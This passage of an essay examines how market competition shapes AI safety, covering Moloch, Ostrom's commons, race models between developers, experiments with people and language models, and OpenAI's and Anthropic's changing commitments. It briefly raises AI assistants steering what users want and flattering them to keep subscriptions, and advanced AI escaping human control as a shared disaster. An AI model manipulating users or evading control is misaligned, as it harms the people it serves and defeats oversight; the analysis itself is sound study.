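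Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. His reasons for thinking that impossible are weaker for an AI assistant than for a billboard. An assistant talks to a user in private and may remember months of conversation. If she also shops through it, the provider decides which rival offers she sees. Her neighbours' example helps her less, because they don't know what the assistant told her. She can still change assistants, though, and evidence that a provider can determine what she wants is lacking. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, which puts AI on a level with the advertisers Hayek had already considered.

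### Investors who forecast one another

A developer needs capital as well as customers. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will choose. Since the others are doing the same, she has to guess what they expect one another to choose.

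Economists often study this with a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best answer is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best answer is 22, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, it is 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, many first guesses clustered around 33 and 22, so a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to someone who better predicted the other players' guesses.

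Suppose an investor thinks that a developer should delay a release for six months of testing and that the company will be worth more in ten years if it does. If she expects other investors to sell when they hear of the delay, she has reason to sell first. The share price falls even if most investors privately agree with her. Investors in a private company can't sell every day, but they usually plan to sell eventually.

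Defenders of markets reply that a share is also a claim on future profits. Investors who can wait will collect those profits, and by buying when the price is too low, they push it back up. This limits how far prices can drift from value, but it doesn't ensure that they return quickly. A fund manager may be right about the third year but miss the gains because clients withdrew their money after two bad ones.

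### Alexander's Moloch

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) puts many of these complaints into one general form. It describes people who compete for something, such as profit. One of them finds that he can do better by sacrificing something else, such as clean water or decent wages. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or fail. In the end, the competitors' relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed. Alexander uses Moloch, the monstrous god of an Allen Ginsberg poem, as a name for this process, which nobody controls and which may produce a result everybody hates.

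His clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm earns 1,000 dollars a month, but the waste from each one lowers every farm's earnings by a dollar, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns 700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns 999 and the others earn 699 each. He gains 299 dollars by switching off whatever the others do, but his choice costs them 999 dollars in total. Once 400 farmers have switched off, they earn only 600 each, less than the 700 they earned when everyone filtered. But those who still filter earn 300, so they have no reason to keep doing it.

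Alexander asked why the world isn't already much worse than it is, and gave four reasons:

- Spare resources let people keep things that don't help them compete. Rats on a new island with plenty of food can afford to make art, until their numbers grow.
- Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable. An owner who never let his workers eat or sleep would soon get no work out of them.
- Competitors often have to please people in order to win. A coffee plantation needs customers who like the coffee and workers who accept the wages. But if it discovers a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, that protection fails.
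- People can coordinate through laws, customs, professions and friendships, which reward restraint and punish cheating.

He expected technology to weaken all four. Robots don't sleep, for instance, and a plantation that uses them needn't attract workers.

With these restraints included, the theory is difficult to refute, because it can attribute the loss of any value to competition and the survival of any value to one of the restraints. However, the forecast that technology will weaken the restraints faster than people can repair them could turn out to be wrong. Alexander supports it with examples rather than measurements, and there are also examples against it, such as the satellites that now help governments catch ships fishing illegally. He allowed that technology could improve coordination a great deal, but doubted that it would be enough.

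The lake is also an extreme case, with a thousand identical farms, an unbranded product, and owners who care only about money. Many companies earn comfortable margins and spend part of them on things their owners or staff value. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that setting this to 95% is almost enough for niceness to win. For the lake, that looks too optimistic. If each farmer values a dollar lost by a neighbour at five cents, switching off the filter costs him about 51 dollars, counting his own lost dollar and 5% of his neighbours' 999, and still saves him 300. He would keep the filter on only if he valued his neighbours' losses at about 30 cents on the dollar or more. A little kindness may do more good by leading people to vote for a rule or report a cheat.

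### Shared resources that people have managed

Alexander's farmers sign a pact to use their filters, but one of them ignores it and the pact collapses. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how real communities have handled such problems. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel that forbade anyone to send more cows to the common mountain pasture than he could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best places to cast their nets. They listed the places, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one place every day. Each fisher wanted his turn at the good places, so he noticed at once if somebody else had taken his spot.

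Ostrom recorded failures too, including other Turkish fisheries where newcomers kept arriving and nobody could limit the catch. The groups that succeeded usually knew who belonged, made their own rules, watched one another and punished a first offence lightly. Similar rules would save Alexander's lake. If each farmer paid 2 dollars a month for inspectors who checked one farm in ten, a fine of 3,000 dollars would cost a cheat 300 dollars a month on average, a dollar more than he gains by cheating. Each farmer would then earn 698 dollars a month instead of nothing. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can escape such a trap without an outside ruler and without dividing the resource into private property. They don't refute Alexander, since he listed coordination among his restraints.

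AI developers have some of the advantages of Ostrom's successful groups. The leading developers are few and know a good deal about each other. But training runs in a data centre are much harder to count than cows on a mountainside. A villager who overgrazed the pasture also ruined his own summer grass, whereas much of the harm from a careless AI release falls on people outside the industry. Developers could therefore comply fully with an agreement that does not protect those people.

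### How far market failure explains AI safety

Bengio and colleagues combine several of these objections in their discussion of markets. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose market share to those that put speed first, because testing takes time. Countries may face a similar choice if they see AI as strategically important and believe others are taking fewer precautions.

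The passage is cautiously worded, and its argument runs mostly from incentives to likely behaviour. It has no estimate of how far developers' spending on safety falls below what would be best for society. Some of their behaviour is more careful than one would expect from the objections alone. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several companies added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Concern for reputation, fear of regulation or staff convictions could explain this. But most of these measures are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well they work over the long term.

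### Comparing real markets with real alternatives

Alexander doubted that rival groups could keep competition in check forever. He hoped for a single authority above the competition, and eventually for a superintelligence that shares human values. His familiar example was a monarch, who has no rivals to beat, though he granted that the monarch might turn out to be a Stalin. But real monarchs do face competition, because they have to keep generals and officials loyal or lose the throne.

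The economist Harold Demsetz warned against comparing actual institutions with ideal ones. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, called this the "nirvana approach": a writer finds that a market falls short of the ideal and concludes that it is inefficient, without asking whether any real alternative would do better. His target, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, was Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who proved the first welfare theorem. Demsetz named three fallacies that this approach encourages, and all of them are easy to commit about AI:

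- The grass is always greener. Private developers spend too little on safety, so a government laboratory would spend the right amount.
- The free lunch. Every model should go through a year of audits, as if the audits and the delay cost nothing.
- People could be different. The problem would disappear if managers and officials stopped caring about their careers.

Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) points out that self-interested legislators pass real policies and self-interested regulators carry them out, but that this doesn't mean every policy will fail. Defenders of markets can commit the same fallacies, for example by comparing a clumsy regulator with a world in which customers always find out about bad products. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own earlier work on property rights analysed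 only one institution while claiming to compare several. The kind of common property that Ostrom studied was a real alternative to private ownership.

The obvious alternative to commercial AI development is state control, and governments have mishandled dangerous technologies before. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government didn't admit the truth until 1992. In 1983, Soviet engineers testing a Chernobyl-type reactor at another nuclear plant found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power, but nobody corrected the fault before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Also in 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, the contractor's managers withdrew it, and seven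 astronauts died. The Soviet programmes had no customers or shareholders to please and NASA was not trying to make a profit, but all of them had schedules to meet, prestige to protect or secrets to keep.

A list of disasters can't establish whether states or companies are safer, because it leaves out the years in which nothing went wrong. Private industry has had disasters too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and before the first crash Boeing had not told pilots about the flight-control software involved. It is more informative to compare two state programmes that used similar technology. The US Navy says none of its reactors has had an accident since its first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955. In the Soviet navy, a cooling failure aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight of the crew within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling killed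 ten people in 1985. Both were state programmes, so state ownership can't explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that Hyman Rickover, who ran the American programme for three decades, insisted on cautious designs and examined crews strictly.

Regulating private developers is another alternative, but it has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to pass, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now get better results by having a model do more computing each time it answers, so these rules may miss the systems they were meant to cover. Waiting for good evidence before regulating can leave people unprotected, but a bad rule adopted too early can be hard to change.

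A state laboratory would have less reason than a company to flatter users so that they renew their subscriptions. It might still rush to beat another country's laboratory, and it could find an embarrassing test result easier to keep secret than a company would, because it could classify the result. Its inspectors would need the power to stop a project that their own government wanted finished.

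## How competition affects developers' choice between speed and safety

A developer that wants to test a model for longer may release it early because it expects a rival to do so. Suppose two developers have finished similar models, and each can either release now or test for another six months. If both test, each earns 60 million dollars. If only one releases now, it wins many of the other's customers and earns 80 million, while the one that tests earns 20 million. If both release now, refunds and repairs cut their earnings to 40 million each. The table shows what developer A earns, in millions of dollars.

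| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 60 | 20 |
| A releases now | 80 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, A earns 20 million more by releasing now. The rival has the same payoffs, so both release now and earn 40 million each, instead of the 60 million each would have earned if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners each confess to shorten their own sentence and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Alexander's example of fish farms polluting a lake has the same structure, with a thousand players.

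A race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from this game in two ways. The first developer to succeed might take nearly all the gains, which makes coming second much worse than losing some customers. A catastrophe caused by the winner's system would also harm developers that had lost the race or never entered it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to that rival. Much of the later work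 starts from this paper, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses its set-up.

Suppose everybody knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of its only rival, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can overtake it only by dropping below 0.3, which would give the rival an expected payoff slightly below 0.3. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 40%. But if enmity is 1, the rival considers losing as bad as a disaster and will overtake if it can. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. In this model, the risk is highest when the race is close and the developers are enemies.

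### When a shared disaster makes restraint stable

People who think a pause is hopeless often assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash argued that building AGI, unlike building nuclear weapons, is the same act as using it, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

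The essay's reply is a small model in which two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever is first may lose control of the AI, which is a disaster for both sides. For illustration, winning is worth 100 to a side, losing is worth −100, and a disaster is worth −900. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
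|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 50 | −100 |
| Both sides build | −45 | −180 |
| Only the other side builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the other side does. At 20%, a side that expects the other to pause prefers to pause too, since 0 is better than −100. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both sides pausing is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice if the other doesn't. The sides need to assure each other that they have paused, but neither has to threaten the other with punishment.

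The game changes at the probability where building alone is worth exactly nothing, which is

W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a disaster. With the numbers above, that is 100 / 1,000, or 10%, far below Ash's 50%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. The cost of losing doesn't appear in the formula, so the fear of domination by a rival can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make it more costly to trust a rival that then builds in secret.

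People disagree enormously about how good winning would be (W) and how bad a disaster would be (D). Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Under the formula, this means he considered that disaster about 300,000 times as bad as winning was good. A commenter on the essay suggested that an individual leader might see much more to gain, because building superintelligence quickly might let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as a disaster would be bad, the threshold would be 50%. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation would bring most of the benefits that people expect from racing, at much lower risk. If so, winning the race adds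 less than it seems to, and the threshold falls.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even an enormous disaster would not deter the competitors. This looks opposite to the earlier conclusion because the two arguments compare different rows of the table. Tan assumes that the race has begun and the rival is going ahead anyway, so the choice is between the last two rows. At a 20% chance of disaster, joining the race is better by 80. If a disaster cost 9,000 instead of 900, the payoff would be −1,800 for joining and −1,880 for staying out, still a difference of 80. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because this side suffers it either way. Tan calls the conditions in which rational competitors go ahead at an expected loss the "suicide region".

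The cancellation holds only if the danger is the same whether one side races or two. Suppose the second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, perhaps because both would then hurry. Joining would now be worth −270 and staying out −260, so a side should stay out even if it was certain its rival would continue. Together, the two arguments make a good case that restraint is possible but fragile. Each side would hold back if it trusted the other, and most of the danger comes from expecting the other to race.

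Tan proposes two ways to reduce the pressure on developers to release unsafe AI. Courts could hold developers liable for the harm their systems cause, or developers could agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter unsafe releases because the same faults in an AI system also cause smaller disasters.

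### Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more developers, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and doom is more likely.

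When the number of developers passes a critical point, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose a developer values winning at 100 and doom at -100. If there are two developers and the chance of doom is 20%, each expects half of 80, minus 20, which is a gain of 20. If there are five and their hurry has raised the chance of doom to 30%, each expects a fifth of 70, minus 30, which is a loss of 16. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one drops out, the other four continue. Even if its exit lowers the chance of doom to 28%, it expects a loss of 28, so it does better to stay in and expect a loss of 16. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win.

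This is one reason the heads of AI companies might warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds every company would free each of them from the pressure to keep up. Other explanations also fit their behaviour, such as a wish to look responsible or to burden smaller competitors, and the model gives no way to choose between them.

Limiting developers' computing power would delay AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it does not always make AGI safer. When there are few developers, extra resources lower the chance of doom because each developer can devote more to safety as well as speed, but above a critical number of developers, extra resources raise that chance. The best policy may therefore be to have fewer developers and give them ample resources.

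Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of developers in an earlier model. In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Restrictions do not harm the developer directly, but they weaken its product in the competition that follows. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted product. A developer that is more restrictive than the least restrictive one therefore becomes less competitive without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restriction. That level depends on the developer that values winning most. If small advantages are decisive enough, all developers drop all restrictions, even when they value winning far less than they fear the catastrophe.

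Competition between two developers produces the most recklessness if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. A lone developer would be more careful, and adding more rivals reduces the recklessness. If customers divide in proportion to the strength of each product, a developer that makes its product 1% stronger gains 0.25 percentage points of the market when it has one equal rival, but only 0.09 points when it has nine. The reward for taking a slightly larger risk therefore shrinks as rivals are added, while a catastrophe remains just as bad.

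Polborn helped write both papers, so the difference comes from their assumptions. In one model, developers divide a fixed pool of resources, while in the other, the least safe product alone determines the risk. Both models support the claim that rivalry is more dangerous than a single developer, but neither is enough to show that five developers are more dangerous than three.

### Keeping pace with safety research

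The developers in Armstrong's model choose once, before they see what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, slower than the developers' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both developers' profits. Racing means always going at top speed, and pacing means that both developers move along the threshold together.

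Suppose a month at top speed adds 2% to a developer's profits and takes 1% from its rival's, and safety research moves at half the top speed. If both developers race, their profits grow by 1% a month. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 0.5%. Both therefore do better by racing if the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is below the extra 0.5% a month that racing brings.

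Now suppose that one developer is slightly ahead and considers slowing down while its rival races. Until the rival catches up, nobody crosses the threshold, so the leader avoids the risk. But it gives up half of the 2% a month that it gains from its own progress. Slowing down alone is worth it only if the risk is above 1% a month. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives these results, here with a constant risk beyond the threshold:

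- Below 0.5% a month, racing is an equilibrium, and the two companies can't keep up a permanent agreement to pace.
- Between 0.5% and 1%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company prefers that both pace, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1%, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The middle range is again a stag hunt, in which two companies can stay in a race that neither wants if there is no penalty for racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that is determined to race loses only about 1.5% of the value of its future profits, so even a small penalty for racing would have led it to slow down.

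These thresholds reflect the companies' interests, which may be very different from everybody else's. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They would keep racing despite a risk of 0.4% a month, which is nearly 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took society's losses into account.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a company gives up less by waiting for it. The racing equilibrium still exists, though, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the developers can. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

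Pacing can hold in the middle range because each developer expects that if it cheats, the other will find out and start racing. But when companies keep new models to themselves for a while before release, a cheat can build up a lead before it is discovered. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing breaks down in that range if the delay is too long, though it survives any delay when the risk is high enough. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing more about rivals could increase the danger, because a team that learns the race is close has a reason to cut safety, but the teams in their model could not respond later to what they saw. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to real developers, who can change course, but their model has only two companies and assumes that safety research advances regardless of what those companies do.

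### How strong the contest would have to be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each pressure contributes. The model has three developers and covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe; both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, going slower usually reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before AI reaches each new level of capability.

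Gan asks how much a month's delay by all three developers would have to reduce the risk before one of them would accept its own part of that delay. The reduction is in cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each moment. The answer has three parts:

1. Discounting accounts for 0.25% a month, because a reward that arrives a month later is worth that much less. A rule-maker choosing one speed for all three developers would consider only this.
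2. The externality adds 0.50%. If one developer slows down alone, it reduces the total risk by only a third as much as if all three did. It therefore needs three times 0.25%, or 0.75%.
3. The contest adds 7.5%. Arriving a month later makes the developer less likely to win the commercial prize, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5%. This is also multiplied by three.

The total is about 8.3%, 33 times what the rule-maker would require. The next table shows the model's results without one or both of the pressures that a common rule removes.

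| Pressures at work besides discounting | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The externality amplifies the danger from the contest, so the share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 39%. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

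Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. Gan did not measure the contest in any real market. The 7.5% is the part that discounting and the externality do not explain. The calculation therefore shows only that if developers will race that fast and the danger is that great, something much stronger than impatience must be driving them. That could be competition for a prize, but a developer that believes the risk is small would also race.

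The common rule is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If only one developer slows to the rate in the common rule, its rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one developer committing to slow down, since rivals in their model respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and by speeding up if it is small.

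In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety makes racing less dangerous, so developers race harder and lose part of the safety benefit. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall, to about 54%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

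### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

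Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%.

The scoring may help explain this. In a nine-round race (the average length) against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and ends with 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize unless they lose everything, and can expect about 103 points on average if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%. The higher maximum therefore barely reduces the incentive to get slightly ahead.

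After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their opponents' Unsafe choices. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the reduction was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also didn't hold for players who had just played Unsafe. Because the researchers found these patterns afterwards, a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

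The game also leaves out the risk of a shared disaster. Only the winner can lose everything, and only through their own unsafe choices, so a reckless opponent can't cause a careful player to lose everything. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people behave when they compete for a prize, but it can't show whether they would take fewer risks if their opponent's recklessness could ruin them too.

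In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the players' positions and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate a choice's payoff. The models' later choices sometimes changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the labels used for answers, even though the rules stayed the same.

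Two models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to an opponent's last move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. If a model's choice depends on how the options are labelled, it is poor evidence that the model favours speed over safety. For now, these results give little reason to think that AI systems have learned a general habit of racing, which would be a form of Reading 2.

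### Customers, beliefs and useful safety work

These models deal almost entirely with interactions between developers. In Gan's model, for example, a developer earns no money from computing power it moves from research to serving customers. Real developers have to pay for their research with sales or investment, and customers can leave a company whose products harm them.

Customer demand for safety could remove the dilemma. Suppose that, in the first table of this section, customers prefer the developer that tests. If only one developer releases early, it now earns 50 million dollars instead of 80 million, while the one that tests earns 70 million instead of 20 million. Developer A then does better by testing, whatever its rival does. Some safety work also improves the product directly. An AI model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do something dangerous and is easier to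 sell, so developers have a commercial reason to do that work. In the game-theory models, by contrast, every gain in safety means a loss of speed or power.

Most of the models also assume that developers agree about the danger, but one developer may think a catastrophe almost impossible while another thinks it likely. Polborn's result about the most reckless developer suggests that when developers disagree, the least worried company could set the pace for all the others.

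However, customers can't correct flaws they can't see, which is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. Buyers will notice if a coding assistant deletes their files, but not if the company skipped testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can therefore earn a good reputation for reliability while cutting the safety work that protects people against disasters.

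## What AI companies have done when profit and caution conflicted

The race models assume that every developer pursues its own payoff, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to make advanced AI go well for everybody. Two economists argued in the early 1950s that competition removes companies that don't act as if they wanted profit, which is a reason to expect the founders' intentions to make little difference.

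### How competition could override a founder's aims

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be travellers the next day, although none of them chose it for a good reason. Alchian thought companies were in a similar position. Nobody can be sure which decision will bring the most profit, but profitable firms survive and others copy them, while firms that lose money disappear.

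Milton Friedman used a similar argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager may act out of habit or by chance. If those actions happen to match what a well-informed profit-seeker would have done, the firm makes money and grows. Otherwise, it loses money and survives only as long as outsiders keep funding it.

Alchian's version leaves more room for caution than Friedman's. In it, a company needs some profit, not the largest possible one, and only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. By this reasoning, a careful AI developer could survive if its rivals were all careful too.

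Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that this kind of selection is slow and works only if profitable firms use their profits to expand. If a careless firm grows by 20% a year and a careful one by 18%, the careless firm takes 41 years to become twice as large, and the market will have changed many times by then. In the meantime, a firm with high margins or patient investors has slack to pursue goals other than profit.

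The first half of Winter's objection is weaker for AI companies because they are growing so fast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the $2.5 billion it took in during the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If caution had cut that growth to sevenfold, Anthropic's revenue would be about half as large after a single year. But the second half of the objection may be stronger than usual, because investors have given these companies enormous sums.

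A company that gives up a restraint as soon as it becomes expensive is evidence for Alchian and Friedman, while one that keeps paying for a restraint and stays in business is evidence for Winter. Restraint that also saves the company money is weak evidence either way, so the value of each case as evidence depends on whether caution cost the firm money or protected it.

### OpenAI's change of corporate form

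OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

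In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board still had legal power over the company, but it could not use that power without losing the employees on whom the company's value depended.

Investors then asked for a more ordinary structure. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, it kept the right to reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would lose control. It dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders'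 interests. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors.

This is close to what Friedman described. OpenAI was spending more than it earned, so it depended on outside money, and keeping the cap could have cost it $20 billion from one investor alone. The nonprofit kept control partly because public officials insisted on it. The episode is weaker evidence about safety. A company's legal structure determines who receives the profits and who appoints the board, but a company that doesn't cap investors' returns can still hold back a dangerous model.

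The pressure also predates most of these investors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation to OpenAI's executives by Page Hedley, who joined the company in 2017 and was its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. As he remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win.

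### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

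Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. The company's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats the remark.

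The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up research, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can make strong arguments that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
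| One rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

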